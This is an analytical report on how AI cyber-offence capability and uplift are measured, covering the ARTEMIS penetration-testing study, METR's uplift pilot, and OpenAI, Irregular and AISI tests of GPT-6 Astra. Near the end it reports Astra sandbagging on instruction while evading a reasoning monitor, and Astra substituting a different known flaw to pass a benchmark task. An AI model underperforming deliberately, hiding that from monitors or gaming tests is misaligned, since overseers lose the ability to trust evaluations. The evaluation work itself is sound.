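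Active human time is hard to record when people do several things at once. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) of METR report that their time measurements were unreliable for software developers who ran several AI agents at the same time. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour, the researchers have to decide whether each task took an hour or 20 minutes.

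### Cost per success

Write *M* for the model charges across all attempts, *H* for the paid human hours across all attempts, *w* for the cost of one of those hours, *F* for the cost of set-up and *k* for the number of successes. The cost per success is:

*C* = (*M* + *wH* + *F*) / *k*

Failed attempts belong in the total because nobody knows in advance which attempts will succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent attempts a challenge 10 times and succeeds 4 times. Each attempt costs $15 in model charges and needs an hour of supervision at $60. Setting up the agent takes five hours at the same rate.

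| Costs included | Total | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Model charges for the 4 successful attempts | $60 | $15 |
| Model charges for all 10 attempts | $150 | $37.50 |
| Model charges and supervision for all 10 attempts | $750 | $187.50 |
| All of these and set-up | $1,050 | $262.50 |

Leaving out failures understates the model charges by a factor of 2.5, and leaving out supervision has an even larger effect. Failures can also cost more than successes, since a stuck agent may run until it has spent its whole budget. Set-up adds $75 per success with 4 successes, but would add only $7.50 with 40. If no attempt succeeds, the formula is undefined, and researchers should report the total they spent.

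### ARTEMIS on a real network

Lin, Jones and colleagues reported the cost of an AI agent's work in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (December 2025). They tested their agent harness, ARTEMIS, alongside ten professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses.

The target was a large research university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. The study compared human testers to agents working alone, so it was not an uplift trial, which would compare people who have AI to people who don't. The testers' instructions did not mention AI tools, so some testers may have used them.

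Each tester had four days of access to the network and worked for about ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, and Lin and colleagues scored the first ten. A supervising model assigned work to an average of 2.8 sub-agents at a time, so the scored period may have included about 28 hours of sub-agent running time. One configuration used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used several supervising models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

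Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational problem to 8 for a critical one. It also earned points for how difficult the flaw was to detect and exploit, with a deduction if the tester or agent confirmed the flaw without exploiting it.

| Entrant | Valid findings / submissions | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring tester | 13 / 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
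| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 / 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest tester | 8 / 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 / 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex harness | 4 / 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring tester | 3 / 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

The multi-model version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten testers, and the GPT-5 version outscored five. These ranks could easily have been different, because Lin and colleagues scored one run of each configuration and acknowledge that their sample was too small for adequate statistical tests. With one more critical finding, the second-highest-scoring tester would have ranked ahead of both versions.

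The scoring also affected the ranking. The testers were instructed to work as they normally would and give a client the best value, but the score also rewarded technical difficulty. The tester with the highest severity score, 64, came fourth overall. ARTEMIS with several models did well on both parts of the score, ranking second on severity and third on complexity.

The time records have gaps too. Lin and colleagues counted testers as active if they had typed within a three-minute window, and found that active time did not correlate with success. This measure may miss much of the work of someone who spends ten minutes reading scan results. With only ten people, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The highest-scoring tester had done a lot of scouting before receiving the test machine, and the ten hours do not include that work.

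### Testing the cost comparison

The GPT-5 configuration cost $291.47 in model charges over 16 hours, or $18.21 an hour. The other cost $944.07, or $59 an hour. Lin and colleagues compare these figures with an average US penetration tester's salary of $125,034 a year, which is about $60 an hour for a 40-hour week. They conclude that agents like ARTEMIS are already competitive on cost for what they deliver.

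The cheaper ARTEMIS configuration cost 31% as much as the other, which is closer to a third than to the rough quarter given in the ARTEMIS paper. The paper also says the two found a similar number of vulnerabilities. Each submitted 11 reports, but the cheaper one had 6 valid findings and the other had 9.

Cost per valid finding is a fairer comparison than hourly rate. The table below uses each configuration's average hourly rate for the ten scored hours and an assumed salary of $60 an hour for the testers, who averaged 6.9 valid findings. The last two columns add costs that the study did not calculate. They assume that rejecting each false or duplicate report takes an hour of staff time, that a person watches the agent throughout, and that both tasks cost $60 an hour. These three assumptions are invented.

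| Entrant | Model charges or salary only | Plus rejecting bad reports | Plus a full-time watcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | $30 | $80 | $180 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | $66 | $79 | $146 |
| Average tester | $87 | $89 | $89 |

False reports remove most of the cheaper configuration's advantage. Five of its 11 reports were false or duplicates, compared with 2 of the 71 reports from all ten testers. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the system had only sent it back to the login page. The scoring formula did not penalise such reports, so an agent could rank well even if its reports created a lot of work for the organisation receiving them. The real cost depends on how long each report takes to reject, and an experienced person might recognise some in minutes.

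Live oversight makes a larger difference to the cost. A member of the research team watched every agent session and could stop it, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. Lin and colleagues took these precautions because an agent's mistake could have disrupted systems that people depended on. A company might need less supervision after gaining experience with an agent. If one person could watch ten agents at once, oversight would add only $6 an hour per agent.

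The salary also understates what a tester costs. If taxes and benefits add 30%, and the tester spends three-quarters of paid hours on testing, an hour of testing costs the employer about $104 and the average valid finding about $151. But similar overhead applies to the people who watch agents and check their reports, so this adjustment favours the agent only if it needs less human time. Each tester in the study received a flat $2,000, or about $200 an hour for ten hours' work. At that rate, a valid finding cost about $290, more than any ARTEMIS figure in the table.

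Developing ARTEMIS was a set-up cost, and probably a large one. On Cybench, a CTF benchmark, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the challenges in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in a simpler harness called CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, so the harness seems to have mattered a great deal there. The team also designed a second version of ARTEMIS after studying how one of the strongest testers had worked. If the scored runs used that version, they benefited from a professional's work on the same target. Because Lin and colleagues released ARTEMIS publicly, later users can avoid most of the development cost.

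A cost comparison should also account for which flaws the agent misses. An organisation that replaced its testers with ARTEMIS would get a different set of findings, even if it paid less. Eight of the ten testers found a critical flaw that involved a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS struggled to use. But both ARTEMIS configurations broke into an older server that the testers had abandoned because their browsers would not load its page.

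Lin and colleagues also tested whether hints would help. They chose four flaws that professional testers had found and the GPT-5 configuration had missed, and gave the configuration five levels of hint for each, with up to two hours per attempt. It succeeded in 8 of the 20 attempts and found each flaw at least once. At $18.21 an hour, the model charges come to at most about $91 per success. That figure excludes the testers' work in finding the flaws, which the researchers relied on to write the hints.

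The study gives good evidence that an agent could find serious flaws on a real network for a few hundred dollars in model charges. It doesn't establish that a supervised agent cost less per valid finding than a human tester. An attacker who didn't care about damaging the network could save the cost of supervision. But the IT staff in this test approved actions they would normally have blocked, so against active defenders more attempts would probably fail and each success would cost more.

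### METR's fixed-task pilot

ARTEMIS worked without a human partner, whereas METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) studied people working with AI. The pilot's task came from AI research, not cybersecurity. Participants had to minimize the running time of a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and limited each person to eight hours of active time.

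Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 active hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight. Dividing 8 by 4.4 gives METR's estimate of a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This method avoids a problem with RAND's figure of 2.2 for novices, which covered only those who finished a challenge. A script can get gradually faster, so researchers can include results from participants who never find the best solution.

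The speed-up depends on the level of performance at which researchers compare the groups. Suppose the Opus group's script takes 31 minutes to run after five hours of work and 30 minutes after eight. If the Fable group's script is always one minute faster, it will take 30 minutes after five hours of work. The calculation then gives a 1.6-fold speed-up, although the scripts differ by only a minute. When progress has nearly stopped, small differences in performance become large differences in time, so the estimate is also more sensitive to chance. Publishing both groups' performance at each hour would let readers check for this.

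Limiting active human time does not by itself limit how long the model runs. If one model does more work while the participant is away, its group may get further in the same number of human hours but spend more on computing. A full comparison would include model charges.

METR describes its notes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research posts. The pilot also used only one task, so even a precise estimate would not show how much Fable 5 helps with AI research in general. The choice of task can change the result considerably, because people tend to work on different things when they have AI. In a note, METR (2026) argues that uplift is likely to be smallest on the tasks people did before they had AI and largest on the tasks they do with it, with the uplift in the value of their work in between.

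An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose someone spends four hours a day scanning networks and four hours reading code, and AI makes the scanning five times as fast but doesn't help with the code. The same day's work now takes 4.8 hours, an uplift of about 1.7. If the person still works eight hours, split equally, the four hours of AI-assisted scanning would have taken 20 hours by hand. That day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 3. A cyber trial with a fixed task could produce either figure, or one in between, depending on how much of the task was scanning.

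### An older model as the baseline

METR's pilot measured how much faster people worked with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6. To estimate uplift over no AI, researchers would also need to know how much Opus 4.6 helped. If all the comparisons use the same level of performance, the ratios multiply:

speed-up over no AI = (speed-up of new model over old) × (speed-up of old model over no AI)

The pilot's speed-up of 1.8 with Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 doesn't determine the speed-up over working without AI. If people with Opus 4.6 were three times as fast as people without AI, the total speed-up with Fable 5 would be 5.4. If Opus 4.6 had slowed people down to 0.8 times their unaided speed, the total would be about 1.4. People without AI might also never reach the performance that the Opus group reached in eight hours, in which case the speed-up over working without AI would have no finite value.

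This limitation is worth accepting because a control group without AI has become difficult to recruit. In August 2025, METR began a new study of productivity in which developers would do some of their tasks without AI. Becker and colleagues found that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and believe this probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who agreed to participate.

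Developers who did join could still bias the result through the tasks they submitted. One told METR (2026) that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because they feared having to do them without AI. If many developers did this, the study lost the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Giving everyone the same task removes that choice, and giving everyone a capable model makes people less likely to refuse to take part.

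Another option is to estimate the unaided time instead of measuring it. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes doing this for a set of tasks and then having engineers complete them with the latest AI. It estimates that 50 tasks, each taking about an hour with AI, would cost roughly $10,000 for every new model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as cybersecurity. This would be cheaper than paying people to do the tasks by hand, but errors in the estimated times would distort the results. If researchers estimate 80 hours for a task that really takes 40, they will report twice the true speed-up.

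### What a cyber trial could take from the pilot

A cyber trial could randomly assign novices to an older or a newer agent, give both groups the same target and eight hours of active time, and record their progress throughout. A developer could then learn before release whether the newer agent makes novices more capable attackers than the one already on the market does. Because the trial would not measure how dangerous the older agent already was, a developer whose safety threshold is based on uplift over conventional tools would still need a group without AI.

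An attacker may make no visible progress for hours and then gain access all at once, whereas a script's running time can improve by a second. Awarding points for intermediate steps would help, but the measured speed-up would then depend on how far apart the researchers placed those steps. They would also need to count refusals, because a newer model that refuses more requests could appear less helpful than the older one.

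The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose most people's times to reach a given level fall within about a factor of two of the typical time (a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale). With ten people in each group and a measured speed-up of 1.8, the 95% interval would run from about 1.1 to 3.0, so the trial could barely distinguish a large improvement from none.

Older models may also become unavailable. Researchers could then compare each new model with the one before it and multiply the results, but the errors would accumulate. Three comparisons of that size, each with a speed-up of 1.8, would give a total speed-up of 5.8, with an interval from about 2.3 to 14.5. Occasionally including a group without AI would give the series a new baseline. This may be easier in a novice trial than it was for METR, because people who have never attacked a computer aren't used to doing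 it with AI and so have no habit to give up.

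## Experts who supervise but do not direct: OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

METR's pilot measured what people achieved with a model's help, but in two tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's security experts had to avoid helping the model. They supervised it for safety while it attacked a web browser and an operating system, and checked whether its attacks worked. The attacks on both targets worked, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks. The tests are evidence about how little expertise the model needs from its user, but they do not measure uplift because OpenAI had no comparison group.

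### The Critical threshold

OpenAI built the tests around its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under these rules, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which need short names here:

- **Zero-day condition:** without human intervention, the model can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them.
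- **Whole-attack condition:** given only a high-level goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

An exploit is code or input that turns a flaw into a working attack. A hardened system has extra protections that make its flaws harder to exploit.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to do so. By then OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards.

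If experts had directed the model, a success would have been hard to interpret under either condition. If a specialist tells a model which component to examine and the model finds a flaw there, nobody can tell whether it would have chosen that component by itself.

In most research with AI agents, according to OpenAI, a human researcher directs the agent's actions, asks it to expand on the researcher's own ideas, points it at a part of the target that the researcher knows well, and keeps it out of dead ends. The experts in the Astra tests could step in only for safety and to validate results, so the supervision level was "goal and check".

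A test of this kind can miss a model that is dangerous mainly when an expert directs it. Suppose model A breaks into 2 of 10 targets alone, but 9 of 10 if an expert spends half an hour directing it on each. Model B breaks into 4 of 10 with or without an expert. Model B does better in an autonomy test, although a skilled team could break into more than twice as many targets with model A.

But expert hours are scarce, which is a good reason to give autonomy a separate threshold. Against 1,000 similar targets, model B would succeed about 400 times with no expert direction, while model A would succeed about 900 times but require 500 hours of expert work. To assess both dangers, a developer needs to test models with and without expert direction.

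OpenAI also summarises Astra's ability in looser terms than the threshold uses, saying that the model can exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed guidance at one step in ten would fit that description but fail the zero-day condition. The rules for the expert-led tests match the threshold's stricter wording.

### The browser and operating-system tests

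OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, ready-to-run builds of the software, and common research tools such as debuggers. The model ran in the standard version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with reasoning set to "Ultra". It could use the web and run up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task.

| Target | What Astra achieved | Clock time |
|---|---|---|
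| Browser build that lacked some production protections | Ran code outside the browser's own sandbox | 29 hours |
| Official stable release of the browser | The same, after OpenAI asked it to adapt the exploit | 12 more hours |
| Operating-system kernel in a hardened configuration | Gained full control from an ordinary user account | Within 12 hours |

A browser's sandbox keeps code on a web page away from the rest of the computer. Astra's exploit got past it, and OpenAI says the attack could therefore run commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. The operating-system attack is a local privilege escalation, in which an attacker who already has some access to the machine uses a flaw to gain full control of it.

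OpenAI's two accounts of the operating-system attack differ. *Path to Astra* reports that the model chained multiple vulnerabilities together, while the later system card reports that it found multiple vulnerabilities but used one of them to complete the exploit. The difference affects how impressive the result is, because chaining several flaws is usually harder than using one, since every link has to work. The system card is more detailed and probably more reliable.

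The experts' checks mattered in the browser test. After 29 hours Astra had a working exploit, and a program that checked only whether the attack ran would have recorded a success. But the experts then found that the browser build being tested lacked some of the protections in the version people use.

Automated tests of the same model had a related problem. ExploitBench tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and Astra scored 100%. On one task, OpenAI found that Astra had failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore warns that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score. It built a second set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two zero-days while working on it.

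### Whether "adapt the exploit" counts as direction

After the experts discovered the problem with the browser build, OpenAI asked Astra to make its exploit work on the official release. Whether this broke the rule against direction depends on what the request contained, and OpenAI has not published its wording. It could have taken any of these forms:

| Possible request | What the person supplies |
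|---|---|
| "Make this work on the official release" | A corrected goal |
| "The build you attacked lacked these two protections" | Knowledge about the obstacle |
| "Keep the first stage and replace the second with this technique" | A research idea |

A request in the first form would be consistent with the experts' instructions, because it changes the target and leaves the method to the model. It also gives the model little information beyond what it would have learned by trying the exploit on the official release and seeing it fail. The second form is closer to help, since diagnosing why an exploit fails can be much of the work, and the third would clearly be direction.

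Even in the mildest version, a person noticed that something was wrong. A novice who wanted to attack ordinary users might have obtained the official release from the start and avoided this problem. But a novice who tested on the wrong build might have mistaken the 29-hour result for a finished weapon. The expert corrected a mistake in the test itself, so this intervention is weak evidence that Astra needs an expert.

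Astra had already spent 29 hours on the browser when, after the correction, it started on the official release. Compromising that release took another 12 hours, for a total of 41. A run aimed at the official release from the start might have taken less time, because Astra would not have developed an exploit for the wrong build. It might also have taken longer or failed, since attacking a weaker version first can help. OpenAI could test this by starting a new session with the official release as the only target and no record of the earlier work.

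Only the first 29 hours of the browser test strictly count as "without human intervention", and in that time GPT-6 Astra produced an exploit for a weakened target. The operating-system test is clearer evidence of autonomy because OpenAI reports no second request in that test. But OpenAI describes human interaction beyond the initial prompt as "minimal", not absent, and does not list when anyone stepped in.

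Safety interventions can steer research too. If a supervisor stops an agent from probing a machine outside the test, the agent may return to the intended target sooner than it would have alone. A list of every intervention and the reason for it would let readers judge how much this mattered.

### What OpenAI did not report

OpenAI writes that its experts supervised "several" evaluations, on software "including" a browser and an operating-system kernel, but it gives results for only these two targets. It doesn't say whether there were others, or how many times Astra attempted each one. The two successes show that Astra can sometimes do this. They would suggest that it often can if these were the only targets, but not if there were 20, in which case each success would also have taken much more effort.

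The number of targets matters most for the zero-day condition, which refers to "many" hardened systems without defining "many". OpenAI's Sandbox Bench does report how many targets Astra failed on. It has 22 challenges in software such as file parsers and language runtimes, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1. But OpenAI says its own security does not depend on these components, which sit inside further layers of protection. Sandbox Bench is therefore evidence that Astra can exploit many pieces of software, and the expert-led tests are evidence that it can exploit two hardened systems, but it takes some judgement to conclude from these results that it can exploit many hardened systems.

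OpenAI does not say which of the two conditions Astra met. The expert-led tests fit the whole-attack condition less well, because breaking out of a browser is usually one stage of an attack on an organisation. AISI's later test, in which Astra took over a simulated company network by itself, fits that condition better.

Neither expert-led test has a cost figure, and elapsed time is a poor substitute. The 41-hour browser test would amount to about 2,600 hours of model running time if all 64 subagents ran throughout, but about 115 hours if an average of 2.8 ran at once, as in the ARTEMIS study. There is also no figure for active human time. Someone who watched the whole browser test would have spent 41 hours on it, while someone who only wrote the prompts and checked the two exploits might have spent far less.

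OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, along with patches written by Astra. It withheld the product names, configurations and details of the exploits because some systems may still be unpatched. This is a sound reason, but without those details outsiders cannot judge how well protected the targets were. OpenAI could name the products once users have had time to install the fixes.

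The lack of a human baseline matters little for the threshold, which concerns only what the model can do. The same system card uses human baselines for some biology tests, where the High threshold concerns meaningful help to novices. For example, it compares Astra's score on virology questions with the scores of 36 virologists.

OpenAI's analysis of cyber threats also assesses uplift, meaning whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs in scenarios such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The expert-led tests are good evidence about expertise, because the experts supplied so little of their own. They cannot show a reduction in time or cost, because nobody measured what a skilled team would need to attack the same browser without Astra.

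OpenAI could have used an older model as a cheaper baseline, as METR did. The system card for the GPT-5.6 models reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. This suggests a large improvement from Sol to Astra. But the Astra card does not report a run of Sol on the same browser and kernel with 64 subagents, so some of the apparent improvement could come from the set-up.

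The results also don't show what an ordinary customer can do with Astra. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Irregular's external tests

Irregular, a security lab, tested Astra for OpenAI and published its own account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The main result comes from FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Irregular plants no flaws in these systems. Depending on the challenge, the model may have to find a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration, so solving a challenge does not always mean finding a zero-day.

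Astra solved 86 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The predictions did not match the models' results very well. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium. Some of these differences could be chance. The Elite challenges do seem more difficult, though. If Astra had the same 39% chance of solving each of them as it had on a Hard challenge, and the results were independent, it would have only about a 3% chance of failing all seven.

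Irregular also tested both models on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long, multi-stage attacks. Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%. On Irregular's set of smaller tasks, Astra succeeded every time at vulnerability research and simulated network attacks, but its success rate at evasion was 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. This evasion rate could limit what Astra achieves against a monitored network. OpenAI mentions no defenders in its browser and operating-system tests.

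Astra's successful solutions cost about a third as much in model charges as Sol's, according to the system card's summary of Irregular's results. This assumes that both models have the same price per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. If Astra's price were three times Sol's, their successful solutions would cost about the same.

### Whether the two sets of results conflict

Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", whereas OpenAI reports exploits for a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In Irregular's browser test, as in OpenAI's, Astra ran code in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed another exploit to escape it, which Astra completed for OpenAI.

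The tests differed in several ways that could explain this:

| | OpenAI's expert-led tests | Irregular's FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|
| Targets with published results | 2 | 226 |
| Internet | Web access | No public internet access |
| Source code | Supplied | Not specified overall |
| Subagents | Up to 64 | Not published |
| Time | Up to 41 hours on one target | Not published |

More computing power probably helps on this kind of task, because subagents can examine different parts of a large program at once. Web access lets a model read documentation and earlier research on the target. Source code saves the work of reverse engineering. Astra had to do that work in at least one of Irregular's challenges, where it found a way to alter text messages on a mobile phone. It isn't possible to say which difference mattered most without knowing Irregular's budgets.

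Irregular and OpenAI may also mean different things by "hardened". Irregular refers to "fully hardened" targets and OpenAI to "hardened" ones, but neither lists the protections it had in mind. A target that met OpenAI's standard might therefore have fallen short of Irregular's.

Astra's seven failures on Irregular's Elite challenges are compatible with its two successful attacks in OpenAI's tests, even if the targets were equally difficult. If Astra had a 20% chance of breaking into each target, it would fail all seven challenges about 21% of the time, and it would average two successes if OpenAI tried it on ten such targets. The seven failures do make a high success rate unlikely under Irregular's conditions. With a 35% chance per challenge, Astra would fail all seven only about 5% of the time.

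A model may also fail because it did not do its best. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had spoiled, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Irregular does not suggest that Astra underperformed in the FrontierCyber tests, but a developer that relied on failures to show that a model was safe would have to rule out underperformance.

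Most plausibly, Astra can sometimes exploit a hardened target when it has a large budget and good access, and usually fails with less. This supports OpenAI's decision to apply stronger safeguards, since an attacker may need only one working exploit for a widely used browser. It is weaker support for the claim about "many" hardened systems. Running Irregular's Elite challenges with OpenAI's set-up and reporting every attempt would test that claim directly.

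### Tests of later models

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to a review by the blogger thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI again rated its newest models Critical in cybersecurity. The review mentions outside cyber tests by AISI and Irregular. AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the most capable models, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. He does not mention a test in which an expert directed the model. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, also concerns what the models can do autonomously.

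No known report from October to December 2026 describes a trial in which an expert directed a frontier model against a sandboxed target. Such a trial may exist, since a report could be overlooked in a long system card and developers do not publish every test. The closest evidence so far comes from a university competition, where a reverse-engineering specialist helped an older agent solve two more challenges.

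A trial with Astra could use a crossover design. Each expert would direct the model against one sandboxed target and only supervise it against another of similar difficulty, with the order and the targets assigned at random. If directing the model cut the average time to a working exploit from 30 hours to 10 but took 6 hours of the expert's attention, an attacker in a hurry would direct it. An attacker with many targets and few experts would let it run undirected, unless it failed much more often that way. Each expert could also attack a third target without AI, which would supply the human baseline that OpenAI's tests lack.

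## How the test environment shapes the result: UK AISI's cyber ranges

OpenAI and Irregular reported different results for GPT-6 Astra on hardened targets, and neither published enough about its targets to explain the difference. AISI has described two of its cyber ranges more fully. In both, an agent attacks a simulated company network by itself, so the supervision level is "goal and check" and the tests do not measure uplift. The builders' choices still strongly affect the success rate, and most of them would matter just as much in a trial with people.

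### How AISI builds a range

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes the simpler range, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack that runs from scouting the network to taking it over. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that AISI groups the steps into nine milestones and that the final objective is to steal data from a protected database. The harder range, Zero Energy, followed later in the year.

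| Design choice | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small company | Research company with separate corporate, management and research domains |
| Route to the goal | Planted weaknesses | No planted route |
| Starting access | Inside the network | Outside by design, but further in than AISI intended |
| Defences | No active defenders or defensive tools | Automated protection on each machine, no security team |
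| Goal | Steal data from a database | Recover the stored credential of the research domain's administrator |
| Internet | Probably available | Off |

A planted route guarantees that the range is solvable and gives researchers a list of steps to score, but some steps would take a human expert much longer than others. Claude Opus 4.6's best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). The commentator Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, equates those steps to 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need (43%). An average step count therefore makes a model that stalls before the long final steps look closer to success than it is.

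The order of the steps also limits what a failure can show. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. In April, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. AISI noted that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, which it had not reached.

Researchers must also decide when to stop a run. AISI gave each run on The Last Ones a budget of up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's progress was still increasing with budget at that limit. A failed run may therefore have needed only more tokens to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least half of its successful runs into failures.

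Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April. By May, AISI had tested a newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview may be better, but two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time by chance. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Two estimates of a person's time

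AISI estimated in April that people would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Bowley attributes an estimate of 14 hours to AISI. That figure appears to come from AISI's earlier methodology paper, which Bowley cites for the times and costs of models before Mythos. If so, AISI either revised its estimate or counted something differently, but it did not explain the change in its April post. Both figures are estimates, not measured times from people who attempted the range.

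The difference matters to Bowley's conclusion that a human expert would be cheaper than Mythos Preview. He estimates that a run cost about $880, or $2,900 to $3,500 per success at the April success rate. He puts 14 hours of an expert's time at $1,750 to $2,625. At the same hourly rates, 20 hours would cost $2,500 to $3,800, so the expert would no longer be clearly cheaper.

The $880 is probably too high as well. Bowley starts with a 100-million-token Opus 4.6 run that cost about $80, then adjusts for Mythos's price per token, which was five times as high, and for heavier token use on the later steps. But AISI limited Mythos to 100 million tokens too, so with a similar mix of tokens, a run could have cost no more than about $400. That is $1,333 per success, less than the expert would cost even at 14 hours. At the success rate AISI found in May, the cost per success would fall to $667. These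 amounts exclude the cost of people to set up and watch the agent, so they don't show which option is cheaper.

Bowley also assumes that the expert always succeeds. Suppose instead that half of the experts finish in 20 hours and the other half give up after 30. Each success then takes 50 hours of expert time. An estimate of how long a successful attempt would take doesn't account for this, because it contains no failure rate. Someone who already knows the route can also easily underestimate how much time another person will lose to dead ends.

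The estimates indicate the rough scale of the attack, which is two or three days of skilled work rather than an hour or a month. They can also help rank ranges by size, but they don't provide the unaided success rate needed to calculate uplift.

AISI could improve the estimate without paying many people to complete the whole range. It could ask a few professionals to attempt some of the milestones, compare their times with its predictions, and record how many of them fail. If they took nine hours on milestones AISI expected to take six, it would make sense to raise the 20-hour estimate to about 30.

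### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* announced that two models had solved it.

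| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Leaving that run out is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would only lower the success rate to 92%.

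The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, but this was its fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. Both Astra models solved every completed run, so their medians avoid the distortion in RAND's completion times, which depended on who finished. GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 60% less per run.

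These successes are more impressive because the designers had not planted a route. When designers plant a route, they make sure that its steps connect, and an agent can solve the range partly by recognising familiar types of flaw. On Zero Energy, the Astra models had to find a route themselves. Help Net Security reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do in its earlier ranges.

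It also makes failures harder to interpret. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* relays a report that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal. If every model had failed, nobody could have told whether the models were too weak or the range was impossible. Astra's success showed that the range could be completed, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are now evidence that Sol was less capable under the test conditions, not just that the network was secure.

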